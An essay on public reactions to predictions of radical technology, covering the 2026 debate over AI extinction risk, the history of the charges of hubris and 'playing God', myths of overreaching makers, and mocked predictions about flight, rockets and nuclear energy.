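# How the Public Receives Predictions of Radical Technology: Scorn, Fear and the Charge of Playing God

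## What are people objecting to when they speak of hubris or playing God?

Anyone who predicts that a technology will change the basic conditions of human life can expect a few standard replies. Some people say the idea is absurd and will never work. Others say it will work and end in disaster. Still others say nobody should attempt it, whatever the outcome, and they often call the attempt "hubris" or "playing God". "Hubris" today means arrogant overreach that invites disaster, though the Greek *hybris* was a narrower offence, closer to wanton insult. "Playing God" means taking on powers or decisions that do not properly belong to humans. Critics have made these charges against doctors, geneticists and climate engineers, and now make them against the companies that build artificial intelligence.

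All of these replies appear in one exchange from September 2026. Evan Hubinger leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. After a colleague resigned in protest, Hubinger wrote publicly that the company's staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance above 10 percent within a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, a machine far more able than any person. The computer scientist Cal Newport replied almost at once in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026).

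He does not believe that the agents these companies build can become superintelligent on their own. (An agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, for a next step and then carries it out.) But he believes that agents with hacking tools, few restraints and days of unsupervised running time will cause serious harm, and he compares the labs' plans to mounting Gatling guns on horses and letting them loose in Times Square. He is also angry that these people describe their product as something like a weapon of mass destruction and go on building it. He guesses that they continue because many of them subscribe to an ideology of salvation through technology. His short essay thus combines disbelief, fear, moral anger and suspicion of motives.

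### What the warnings predict

Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every intellectual task. A chess program does not qualify because it is good at only one thing. In The Week's *The god in the machine*, the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg imagines people relying on a system that can reason, plan and negotiate better and more creatively than they can. The term refers only to ability, so a superintelligence might or might not be conscious or wish anyone well.

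An intelligence explosion is the predicted rapid growth in ability once machines can design better machines. Better machines would also be better designers, so each round of improvement could help the next. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how much each round adds. If each round adds half as much ability as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first, and progress levels off. Nothing in the process itself stops the growth if each round adds at least as much as the last and the rounds do not slow down.

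Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, compares the worry about superintelligence to the question physicists faced in 1945 of whether an atomic bomb could start a self-sustaining reaction in the nitrogen of the atmosphere. They could calculate an answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has comparable laws for the growth of machine ability, which is one reason informed people disagree so widely about it. The idea goes back to the 1960s, and a current version appears in Anthropic's report *When A.I. Builds Itself* (2026), which discusses the possibility that AI is getting closer to designing its own successor. Newport attacked the report as scary-sounding in a New York Times essay, which the blog Observational Epidemiology recommended as essential reading in *Newport is also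 the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026).

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Hodan Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, sets out three ways in which a very powerful AI might bring one about. Its makers might unintentionally build a system that behaves harmfully. A state or a terrorist group might use it as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen. Or it might destabilise the world even while doing what it was told. Software that can locate an enemy's nuclear forces, for example, could weaken deterrence and make war more likely. A disaster can be very bad without being existential. Newport's follow-up, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

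### Four responses, and why they come apart

| Response | What the person claims | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Scorn | The technology is impossible, absurd or not worth discussing | Evidence that it works, or a good argument that it will |
| Fear | It will work well enough to do great harm | Evidence that the harm is unlikely, or that people can prevent it |
| Moral objection | People should not do this even if they can and it would work | An argument about right and wrong, or about who may decide |
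| Suspicion | The people making the prediction have motives that make them poor witnesses | Evidence about their motives, or evidence that does not rest on their word |

People who fear a technology, or object to it on moral grounds, usually assume that it could be built, while scornful people deny this. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. The proposal makes sense only to someone who thinks a company might build such a system. Sanders also renewed a demand for a pause on advanced AI, which would suit a person who is concerned only with safety and wants to wait until engineers solve the problem. A permanent ban suits someone who thinks they never will, or who thinks superintelligence is wrong in itself.

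We can tell fear from moral objection by asking whether the complaint would still apply if the technology were safe and beneficial. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Émile Torres (2026) protests that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the consent of the people. Safety would answer only the complaint about danger, because the companies would still be changing everyone's lives without asking, even if they changed them for the better.

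Someone who says flatly that superintelligence can never exist and also that it will enslave humanity contradicts themselves. Most people who sound like this probably mean that they doubt it will come but think it would be terrible if it did, which is consistent. Newport calls superintelligence a fairy tale but fears the agents that people build while they chase it. This is also consistent, because a false belief can be dangerous if powerful people act on it. His follow-up points to hacking attacks in the summer of 2026, which he blames on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In his account, the company loosened the restrictions on experimental agents because it badly wanted progress on a hacking test that it regarded as a milestone toward superintelligence.

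His moral objection rests on what the builders say they believe, so it too holds even if superintelligence never works. A man who fires a gun at someone, thinking it loaded, does wrong even if the chamber is empty. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* makes the same argument in its title. The rule that moral objectors presuppose success therefore has exceptions, and this one became common in the autumn of 2026, when critics took their premise from the builders' own statements.

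Because the claims differ, a good reply to one may miss another or even make it worse. A machine that outperforms the best engineers should shake a doubter but is unlikely to comfort someone who dreads such machines. In testimony, Omaar answers the charge that AI developers are playing God by recalling the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would make a black hole and swallow the Earth, which did not happen. This reply addresses fear, and only partly, since the safety of one machine is weak evidence about a quite different one. It does not address the objection that nobody had the right to take the chance.

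Scornful critics often claim less than they seem to. Newport writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or even whether one is possible. This is a claim about how far we are from building one, and it doesn't rule out building one later. He also dismisses self-improving AI as a trope that futurists have peddled for decades, but an idea's age is not evidence against it.

The suspicion falls on the people making the predictions rather than on the technology. Stephen Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, told readers of Fortune that everyone selling the extinction story "is selling you something". Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that the choice between apocalypse and redemption hides data centres and AI weapons while executives get very rich. Both treat the warnings as a kind of salesmanship.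 Newport suspects nearly the reverse, that the builders mean what they say and their sincerity is the problem. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, combines the two views, arguing that the industry cultivated a myth of its own genius and now seems to believe it.

The suspicions of salesmanship and ideology call for different answers. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reports that the researcher whose resignation prompted Hubinger's post said he had left two months before his shares would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. That is a decent reply to the charge of salesmanship, but it doesn't address the charge of ideology.

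Neither charge, even if true, would settle whether the warning is correct. Russell Moore (2026) makes this point in the title of *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that the executives' reasons may be self-serving but still think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Motives matter much less once there is evidence that outsiders can check. They do matter when listeners have only the speaker's word to go on, and Ball fairly complains that much of the coverage assumed that the people who make the technology must know best.

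### Where the phrase comes from

*Technology results in ‘playing God’ if it denies reality*, an essay in the Catholic publication Our Sunday Visitor, begins with a conversation about AI in which a friend said that the developers were "playing God". Everyone nodded solemnly and understood that this was bad, but the writer was left wondering what exactly "playing God" was.

To play God, according to the Oxford English Dictionary, is to aspire or pretend to omnipotence, to try to control people or events, or "to interfere in matters regarded as beyond the (appropriate) sphere of human influence". The psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young presented these senses to participants in one of the studies in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science* (2019). Ordinary speakers keep in mind the sense about controlling people, which is easy to forget in debates about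 laboratories. In a pilot study by Waytz and Young, people thought that airline bosses who conspire to fix prices were playing God but not tampering with nature. They thought the opposite about drivers whose cars emit carbon monoxide.

The ethical debate also seems to have begun with control over people. The philosopher Massimiliano Simons reports in *Playing God* that the charge first arose in medicine, over the distribution of scarce treatment, and that critics only later turned it on new technologies. A committee in Seattle illustrates the early complaint. In 1960 the physician Belding Scribner invented a shunt, a tube that made regular dialysis possible, so that a machine could clean the blood of people whose kidneys had failed. The treatment cost $15,000 a year per patient, and there were very few machines. Doctors screened the candidates on medical grounds. From the summer of 1961,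 a panel of seven, including a minister, a banker, a housewife and a labour leader, chose which of the remaining patients would live.

Shana Alexander (1962) described the panel's work in Life magazine. The doctors recommended excluding children and anyone over 45, and the panel limited the scheme to residents of Washington state, whose taxes had helped pay for the research. After these exclusions, an eligible patient had about one chance in four of being chosen. The members weighed income, education, dependents and character; one of them argued that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a widow with six. The minister told Alexander of feeling "forced to make decisions I had no right to make", and of having inadequate information. According to the medical magazine Proto (2020), the panel's pastor had at first refused to join, saying "I do not choose to play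 God". People soon called the panel the "God committee".

The members of that panel were troubled that a few people had to choose which of their neighbours would survive. None of them doubted that dialysis worked, and the housewife was delighted that it did. The trouble ended when the shortage did. Machines became cheaper, Medicare (the American public insurance scheme) began to pay for dialysis in 1972, and the committee disbanded. When critics applied the phrase to genetic engineering, and later to synthetic biology, nanotechnology and climate engineering, they were objecting to the power itself rather than to how it was rationed. Producing more engineered organisms would only give a critic of genetic engineering more to object to, whereas producing more dialysis machines had ended the complaint in Seattle.

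People never stopped using the phrase in its older medical sense. *Surrogate Wars*, an article on disputes about the care of dying patients, quotes Mary Schindler on the decision to remove her daughter's feeding tube: "Who are they to play God, anyway?"

The minister in Seattle complained that the panel had neither the right nor the knowledge to decide. Both complaints survive in the modern charge of playing God, which Philip Ball, quoted by Waytz and Young, defines as "Mankind assuming powers beyond our station or our ability to control". The objection to powers beyond our station is moral, so safety tests have no bearing on it, but evidence does matter to the fear that we can't control them. Omaar calls the accusation an emotive metaphor that conveys a narrative more than objective facts. That is fair to some of the people who use it, but whether we can control a technology is a factual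 question, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence is direct evidence on it.

A few scientists and ethicists have accepted the description and denied that it is an insult. Simons cites the ethicist Joseph Fletcher, who wrote "Let's play God", and James Watson, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA, who asked in 2003 who would play God if scientists did not. The Catholic philosopher Joseph Vukov, whose definition Our Sunday Visitor quotes, thinks the fault lies in "occupying a role we cannot fill". By his definition, people can play God and fail at it, so the charge could apply even to builders whose machine never works.

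AI further complicates the charge of playing God. The term "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth popularised in 2023, attributes divine powers to the machine, and its makers may be as helpless before it as anyone else. Some enthusiasts welcome this. The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?* discusses a founder of AGI House, a shared home for AI developers, who told a reporter that AI "displaces God". Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI warns that treating the technology as a god is a form of idolatry. This is a different fault from playing God, because idolaters give authority to something they have made instead of claiming too much of it for themselves.

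## Where does the belief that overreaching makers are punished come from?

The English word "hubris", meaning overconfidence, comes from the Greek *hybris*, which was the name of a crime. In 348 BC a rich Athenian called Meidias punched the orator Demosthenes in the face at a festival where Demosthenes was sponsoring a chorus. In his speech against Meidias, Demosthenes complained less about the blow than about the look, bearing and tone of voice that showed Meidias meant to humiliate him. He also asked the clerk to read out the law on hybris, which allowed any citizen to prosecute such an outrage, even one against a slave. According to *Hybris in Demosthenes' Against Conon*, the word occurs 344 times in the Athenian orators, including 131 times in this speech.

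The classicist N. R. E. Fisher argued in a 1992 book that hybris consists essentially of insults of this kind, acts that "deliberately inflict shame and dishonour on others". *Hybris, Dishonour, and Thinking Big* (Cairns, 1996) quotes this definition and disputes it. Fisher's main authority was Aristotle, who says in the *Rhetoric* that a person commits hybris by shaming someone purely for the pleasure of feeling superior. Someone who hits back does not commit hybris and, on this definition, neither does a robber who knocks a man down for his purse. Hybris in Fisher's sense needs a victim, who may be a god, but it has no special connection with ambition or invention.

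Cairns thinks this gives too little weight to the offender's state of mind. He argues that for Aristotle, hybris in the full sense comes from a settled tendency to overrate one's own worth, often because one is young, rich or lucky. Such a person need not have a victim in mind. In the *Odyssey* a loyal swineherd accuses the goatherd Melanthius of hybris for his swaggering, and on Cairns's reading Melanthius is not thinking about the people he offends. Honour is comparative, so anyone who claims too much of it slights others whether or not they mean to.

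Slaves, whom the Athenian law also covered, are a hard case for both men because they had no official honour to injure. Mirko Canevaro, developing Cairns's view, holds that the dishonour the law addressed was not the slave's. Fisher, in *Whose Honour?*, replies that slaves must have had some honour, however little, and cites a landowner in Xenophon who finds some slaves as hungry for praise as others are for food.

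Cairns's account of hybris more readily includes offences against the gods. His main example is Xerxes, the Persian king who invaded Greece in 480 BC. In Herodotus, Xerxes plans to bridge the Hellespont, the strait between Asia and Europe, and to rule every land the sun shines on. His uncle Artabanus warns that the god lets nobody but himself "think big", and later says that the plan would increase hybris. Cairns thinks both warnings describe the same fault. Fisher separates thinking big from hybris because a Greek could think big without doing wrong. His chapter *Hybris in Ancient Greece* (2025) restates that distinction, though he now concedes that his book underplayed the offender's disposition.

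Cairns seems to be right that a Greek could use the word *hybris* for overreaching towards the gods. In Euripides' *Hippolytus*, the old nurse tells her mistress that resisting love is "nothing but hybris, wishing to be superior to the gods". But she says it to wear down a married woman who is trying not to act on a passion for her stepson, so the accusation was already a way of getting someone to give in. Greeks accused others of hybris, as people still do, but in *Húbris, antiga e moderna* (2024) Cairns reports finding no clear case of a Greek sincerely admitting to it.

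The idea that ruin follows hybris is also Greek. In Aeschylus' *Persians*, the ghost of Xerxes' father says that hybris flowers and bears a crop of calamity, which the offender harvests in tears. Xerxes' bridge is about as close as these passages come to technology, but the gods resent him for wanting to rule two continents and for sacking temples on the way.

English borrowed the word "hubris" late. The earliest quotation in the Oxford English Dictionary, reproduced in Languagehat's *Hubris, Hybris*, is from an 1884 newspaper. It explains hubris as academic slang for the "high-flown insolence" of healthy, well-born boys whom nobody has ever checked, a type Aristotle would have recognised. A commenter on the blog says that by 1933 the dictionary also had an entry for "hybris", meaning presumption, especially against the gods, a sense taken from Greek tragedy. Fisher traces the modern notion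 of hubris as pride before a downfall to classicists who once thought this was the word's general meaning.

The view that the Greek word "hubris" meant exaggerated pride has lasted outside classics. Lookups of "hubris" jumped in April 2012, a hundred years after the Titanic sailed, and Merriam-Webster (2012) defined the word as exaggerated pride or self-confidence and said the Greek word meant the same. It also noted that writers on the Titanic nearly always applied the word to human ambitions, not to anything the crew did.

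### What the makers in the stories did wrong

The stories that modern readers often group together as tales of hubris describe quite different faults, and the punishment often falls on someone other than the maker. Richard Volkman, in *Playing God: Technological Hubris in Literature and Philosophy*, for example, lists Prometheus, Faust, Icarus, Frankenstein and Genesis together as warnings against the temptations of knowledge and technology.

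In Hesiod's *Theogony*, Prometheus is a trickster who cheats Zeus over a sacrifice by keeping back the meat and offering him bones wrapped in shining fat. Zeus then withholds fire from mankind, and Prometheus steals it in a fennel stalk. Zeus chains him up for an eagle to eat his liver, which grows back every night. Zeus also punishes men for the fire by having the gods make the first woman. In Hesiod's *Works and Days*, Zeus calls the theft a plague to men yet to come, but the harm comes from his reprisal rather than from fire itself. Hesiod's moral is that nobody can deceive Zeus. Prometheus has invented nothing, and it is his brother Menoetius whom Zeus strikes down for "mad presumption and exceeding pride".

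Prometheus becomes a benefactor in *Prometheus Bound*, a tragedy traditionally ascribed to Aeschylus, though most modern scholars attribute it to an unknown playwright. Zeus has just seized power and wants to wipe out mankind and start again, and only Prometheus opposes him. Prometheus gives mortals fire and "blind hopes", which stop them foreseeing their doom, and later in the play he says he also gave them medicine. In this version Power, the henchman who oversees his chaining, does accuse him of hybris, taunting him with a verb formed from the word and telling him to go on taking the gods' honours for creatures of a day. His offence is giving the gods' privileges to mortals, and his accuser works for a tyrant. Prometheus admits that he erred and says he did it of his own will. A spectator could pity him, or think him reckless for defying Zeus, without concluding that people should never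 have had medicine.

In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, a Latin poem of about AD 8, the inventor Daedalus wants to escape from Crete, where King Minos controls the sea. He makes wings of feathers and wax for himself and his son Icarus. He tells the boy to keep to a middle course, because the sea will weigh down the feathers if he flies too low and the sun will melt the wax if he flies too high. Icarus enjoys flying, climbs too high and drowns after the wax melts. Daedalus keeps to the middle course and escapes. He curses his skill when he sees the feathers on the water, although the wings had worked. A partridge claps its wings as he buries his son. The bird was once Daedalus' nephew and apprentice, who had invented the saw, and Daedalus had pushed him off the Acropolis out of envy. If Ovid thinks Daedalus deserves his grief, the attack on his nephew is a better reason than the flying.

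The story of Babel takes up nine verses of Genesis 11. People who share one language decide to build a city, and a tower with its top in the heavens, to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered. God says that nothing they plan will be beyond them. He confuses their speech and scatters them, and they stop building. Nobody dies, and in Genesis the tower does not fall. Readers who see pride as the fault can point to the wish for a name and the height of the tower, although the narrator never calls the builders proud. Others point out that God had told people to fill the earth, while these people wanted to stay in one place. On either reading, God stops the work because he expects it to succeed. The story therefore suits people who fear a technology because they expect it to work, and Pope Leo XIV has applied it to AI.

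The legend of the golem of Prague fits badly with the common reading of such stories, in which makers are punished for overreaching. The golem is a clay man whom Rabbi Judah Loew brings to life with the name of God. Loew died in 1609, but the tales connecting him with a golem spread in print only in the nineteenth century. In a familiar version, he takes out the name every Friday so that the golem will rest on the Sabbath. One week he forgets, and this lapse lets the golem run wild until he removes the name just in time. In Yudl Rosenberg's version of 1909, the golem protects the Jews of Prague from false accusations of murder, and the rabbi retires him when the danger has passed. In a much older story from the Talmud, the sage Rava makes a man and sends him to a colleague, who finds that he cannot speak and returns him to dust, and nobody is punished or even scolded. The golem legend does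 suit a warning about machines that escape control, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener used it for one.

In the German chapbook of 1587, and in Christopher Marlowe's play a few years later, Faust's mistake is to sign away his soul for twenty-four years of the devil's service, and he goes to hell when the time is up. He wants knowledge and power beyond a man's share, which supports the usual reading of the story as one of overreach punished. But Marlowe's Faustus spends much of his power on pranks, and good advisers keep telling him that he can still repent. Goethe, who finished his own *Faust* shortly before he died in 1832, sends the hero to heaven, partly because Faust never stopped striving. By then Faust has won land from the sea for a new settlement, and an old couple who would not move have died when his agents burned down their cottage. This episode illustrates the harm done by grand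 projects better than the damnation scenes do.

Mary Shelley subtitled *Frankenstein* (1818) "The Modern Prometheus", and her scientist, Victor Frankenstein, himself states the lesson readers commonly take from the novel. He tells the explorer Walton to learn from his example that knowledge is dangerous and that a man is much happier if he does not aspire to become greater than his nature allows. In the introduction she added in 1831, Shelley also wrote that it would be frightful for a human being to mock the Creator's work.

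Most of the events in *Frankenstein* do not support reading it as a story about a maker punished for overreaching. Victor runs away from the creature on the night it comes to life because he finds it hideous. It learns to speak by watching a family in a cottage, hopes that they will take it in, and turns to murder after they and others have driven it off. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," it tells Victor, and it demands that he do his duty towards it. Bruno Latour concluded in his essay *Love Your Monsters* that Victor's crime was abandoning the creature, not making it. This fits the 1818 text better than the idea of punishment from above. No god intervenes, and the deaths follow from how people treat the creature and what it then chooses to do.

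Latour's reading does not fully account for the second creature. Victor agrees to make a mate for the first, then tears the unfinished body apart because the pair might breed a race that threatens all mankind. He asks whether he has the right to inflict that on future generations for his own benefit. Good parenting would not fully resolve this worry, since even a well-loved creature might have dangerous descendants. Victor's worst failing may be that he did not ask this question before he made the first creature.

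Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour, for artificial people made of flesh. Old Rossum, who discovers how to make living matter, wants to manufacture a man to prove that God is unnecessary. This is as clear a case of playing God as any in these stories, but he produces almost nothing useful. A younger Rossum, an engineer, simplifies the design into a cheap worker, and the business grows. The factory's director hopes to free everyone from toil, the shareholders want dividends, and governments buy robots as soldiers. One of the scientists, at the request of a woman who pities the robots, makes some of them more like human beings, and these robots lead a revolt that leaves one man alive. Most of the people involved mean well or are doing business. Čapek spreads the blame so widely that removing Old Rossum, the only blasphemer, would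 have changed little once the orders were coming in.

### Haldane's Daedalus and Russell's Icarus

In February 1923 the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper in Cambridge called *Daedalus, or Science and the Future*. He said that every great invention, from fire to flying, had been "hailed as an insult to some god". He thought biological inventions fared worse, because people first saw them as perversions. His example was drinking cow's milk, which must once have seemed disgusting but had since become respectable. He expected the same of ectogenesis, growing babies outside the body, and imagined it as the normal way of being born in a future England. He preferred Daedalus to Prometheus as a hero because Daedalus ignored the gods and they never punished him, even though he had helped to breed the Minotaur.

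If people really had called every great invention an insult to a god, the accusation would not help us pick out the bad ones, but any of the inventions might still be dangerous. Haldane knew this from fighting in the First World War, and he opened his paper with a memory of men under shellfire.

Bertrand Russell replied to Haldane in *Icarus, or the Future of Science* (1924), objecting on political rather than religious grounds. Long experience of statesmen and governments had made him fear that science would serve the power of dominant groups rather than make people happy. He expected, for example, that a government with the power to sterilise the unfit would eventually classify its opponents as unfit. In Russell's version, Icarus stands for the populations whom scientists have taught to fly. He and Haldane could both have been right, since Haldane was answering a charge of blasphemy and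 Russell was worried about who would control science.

Volkman shares some of Russell's worry but reaches a hopeful conclusion. He argues that arrogance does most harm when one group can impose its idea of perfection on everybody else, so he favours free, decentralised development over a moratorium. He adds that those who call for a ban also presume to know how the benefits and risks balance. This is a good argument against a single planner, but it is much weaker where one careless developer could harm everyone, because decentralisation increases the number of people who might be careless.

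Isaac Asimov gave the name "Frankenstein complex" to the fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers, and he complained about the endless stories in which they did. In the introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he pointed out that people put handles on knives and banisters on stairs, and argued that they would surely design robots with the same care. The robots in his own stories obey built-in laws, the first of which forbids them to harm a human being, although many of his plots depend on the laws having effects that nobody foresaw.

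Asimov's term "Frankenstein complex" makes the fear sound like an illness. But his answer to it works only if engineers know how to design the right safeguards, and people who have reason to think they don't are not being irrational. It would still be foolish to expect a robot to rebel because Frankenstein's creature did.

### Is this a Western habit?

Kirkham (2006), in *'Playing God' and 'Vexing Nature'*, argues that people who use these phrases often mean to question the virtue and intentions of whoever is acting. She places the phrases in a long, specifically Western tradition of argument about the purpose of technology and the human place in nature. Chinese sources support her up to a point. The *Doctrine of the Mean*, a Confucian classic, says that a perfectly sincere person can help Heaven and Earth to transform and nourish things, and so form a triad with them. The philosopher Pak-Hang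 Wong discussed such Confucian ideas in a 2015 article on climate engineering and the "playing God" argument. If people rightly share in Heaven's work, it is hard to accuse them of trespassing on it, though one can still say they are doing it badly.

In the *Liezi*, a Daoist book, a craftsman presents a king with an artificial man that sings and dances, then winks at the king's concubines. The king is furious until the craftsman takes it apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint. The king then marvels that human skill can equal the Creator's. He means this as a compliment, whereas in a European tale disaster might well have followed such a remark.

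But Chinese writers had warnings of their own. Mencius, the Confucian philosopher, tells of a farmer who tugs at his seedlings to help them grow and kills them. In the *Zhuangzi*, another Daoist book, a gardener who waters his plots by hand hears about a device that would do the work of a hundred trips. He says that he knows of it but would be ashamed to use it, because people who rely on machines come to have machine-like hearts. He does not doubt that the device works, so his objection is a moral one, and it does not depend on offending a god. In a medieval Japanese tale, household tools come to life and take revenge on the owners who threw them out. Their grievance is close to that of Frankenstein's creature.

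Modern attitudes to robots also don't fit neatly into the common contrast between a fearful West and a Japan that grew up on the friendly robot Astro Boy. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007) gave a questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots to 467 people in seven countries, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. The Americans were the most positive and the Mexicans the most negative. About half the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of a robot dog, so the ranking is a poor guide to whole nations, but it doesn't support judging a country's attitudes by its cartoons either. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's *Imagining AI* (2023) gathers studies of stories about intelligent machines from many parts of the world, and they vary too much for a simple division between East and West to be convincing. The fear of usurping a creator's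 role probably owes a good deal to religions whose creator guards that role, but the suspicion that clever people will meddle and make things worse is much more widespread.

### What stories are evidence of

The stories are worth taking seriously for what they show about people. Makers do work in secret, envy their rivals and abandon what they have made. There is also evidence outside literature for the kind of overconfidence shown by Xerxes, who took past luck for a guarantee. Cairns cites a survey of 2,000 founders of new businesses, in which 81 percent put their chances of success at seven in ten or better, and a third put them at ten in ten. But fewer than half of new firms in Britain and the United States last more than five years.

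These stories tell us very little about any particular machine, because the author decides how it behaves. In Frankenstein, Shelley could have let the family in the cottage welcome the creature without changing any of Victor's science. Authors also need something to go wrong, and the story of Daedalus and Icarus might not have lasted two thousand years if both had landed safely in Sicily. Counting the disasters in literature would therefore measure what plots need rather than how often inventions fail. Ovid even gets the danger of flying high backwards, since air gets colder with altitude and a real Icarus would have had more trouble with ice than with melting wax.

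## How often were those who mocked radical predictions right?

Real inventions are better evidence than stories, but estimating how often mockers were right requires looking at the predictions that failed as well as those that came true. The examples people quote most often are ones where the sceptics were wrong. Newspapers or eminent scientists dismissed powered flight, space rockets and nuclear energy, and all three arrived within fifty years.

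### Flight, rockets and nuclear energy

On 7 October 1903 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, tried to launch a man-carrying flying machine over the Potomac, and it dropped into the river. Two days later a New York Times editorial, quoted by IFLScience, called the attempt a "ridiculous fiasco". The writer argued that if evolution needed a thousand years to get a bird with rudimentary wings flying easily, or ten thousand for a bird with no wings, then mathematicians and mechanics might need one to ten million years to get a machine to do the same. The Wright brothers flew at Kitty Hawk on 17 December, 69 days after the editorial, according to *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*, from the aircraft enthusiasts' association EAA.

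The astronomer Simon Newcomb gave better reasons for doubting that a flying machine could carry a person, first in a magazine essay of 22 October 1903 and again in his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. A machine small enough to fit in a watch-case might therefore carry a button around a room, while a copy large enough for a man might never leave the ground. Newcomb also asked how the pilot would land, since speed alone holds the machine up and once it stops it "falls a dead mass".

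The scaling law is correct, but lift also grows with roughly the square of speed. A machine with doubled dimensions weighs eight times as much, and it can carry that weight by flying about 1.4 times as fast. Newcomb knew that speed mattered, but he pictured a surface of 100 square feet moving at a few hundred feet per second, which would have been hard to land. The Wrights used about 500 square feet of wing and flew at about 45 feet per second through the air. They also flew into a strong wind, so their first flight passed over the sand at only 10 feet per second. Newcomb had considered tilting the wing up to slow down, and objected that this would increase the resistance, but more resistance helps a pilot who is trying to land.

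Newcomb wrote that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could carry men long distances through the air, and he thought this as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be. He allowed that a great discovery might change matters, but the Wrights needed no such discovery, because wood, cloth, wire and petrol engines already existed. Even after they flew, people continued to trust authorities like Newcomb. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, an account of how Americans received the news, people dismissed reports of the flights partly because important scientists had already explained in print why such flights were impossible.

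The New York Times made a cruder mistake on 13 January 1920. Robert Goddard, a physicist at Clark College in Massachusetts, had suggested that a rocket could carry flash powder to the moon. The editorial, *A Severe Strain on the Credulity*, accepted that his rocket would work in the atmosphere but objected that it would have nothing to push against in space. It added that Goddard seemed to lack knowledge taught daily in high schools.

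A rocket pushes against its own exhaust. If a rocket of 100 kilograms throws out one kilogram of gas at 2,000 metres per second, the rest gains about 20 metres per second in the opposite direction, with or without air. This follows from Newton's laws of motion, and Goddard had also tested it by firing small rockets in a near vacuum and reported the results in the paper that the Times was mocking. The Times printed a correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 took off for the moon, conceding that further investigation had "confirmed the findings of Isaac Newton". As Gizmodo points out, the correction did not mention the launch.

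The sceptic was closer to right about nuclear energy. After physicists in Ernest Rutherford's Cambridge laboratory split the atom with a beam of protons in 1932, a newspaper quoted in New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* announced that mankind's electrical power might multiply 160 times. Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reprints the London Times report and defends the remark, since Rutherford was discussing proton beams. He was right about that method. A proton that hit a nucleus could release much more energy than it carried, but nearly all of them missed, so the apparatus used far more power than it could return.

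Rutherford may have claimed more than this reason supported. In a version that a biographer later printed, he thought people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy on a commercially valuable scale. He may also not have meant it. The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction cites, argues that Rutherford foresaw a dreadful weapon and played down the prospect to postpone it. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's scorn, the best-known example in nuclear physics, came partly from fear.

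Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently left Germany, read about Rutherford's speech and thought about it while walking through London. Nuclei repel protons because both have a positive charge, but they do not repel neutrons, which have no charge. Szilard realised that if some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, one neutron would lead to two, then four, then eight, and after eighty doublings there would be more than a million billion billion. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to 12 September 1933, the day after the speech. Szilard's first candidate was beryllium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. He had been misled by a wrong published figure for the mass of helium, and he failed to raise the £2,000 he wanted for testing the elements one by one. *Anniversary* therefore slightly oversimplifies when it says the idea worked the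 first time anyone tried it. Chemists in Berlin found at the end of 1938 that uranium splits when it absorbs neutrons, and on 2 December 1942 a team in Chicago ran the first reactor.

The novelist and science writer Arthur C. Clarke divided mistakes of this sort into two kinds in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a failure of nerve, critics have all the relevant facts but refuse to accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, critics reason correctly from the known facts but don't allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke accused Newcomb of the first and Rutherford of the second. The editorial on Goddard doesn't fit either description well, because its writer didn't know something that physicists had known for over two centuries.

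A well-informed person could have caught Newcomb's error in 1903, but nobody in 1933 could have known the fact that Rutherford lacked. This makes the charge of failed imagination easy to abuse, since the promoter of any hopeless scheme can say that the missing discovery is on its way.

### Assemblers and grey goo

Clarke also proposed, half-jokingly, that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, the scientist is very probably wrong. The rule has held up poorly so far for molecular assemblers, which the American engineer K. Eric Drexler predicted in *Engines of Creation* (1986). These machines, the size of large molecules, would build things by guiding other molecules into place. They would be able to make almost any stable structure, including copies of themselves. Drexler expected them to produce cheap goods and repair the human body cell by cell.

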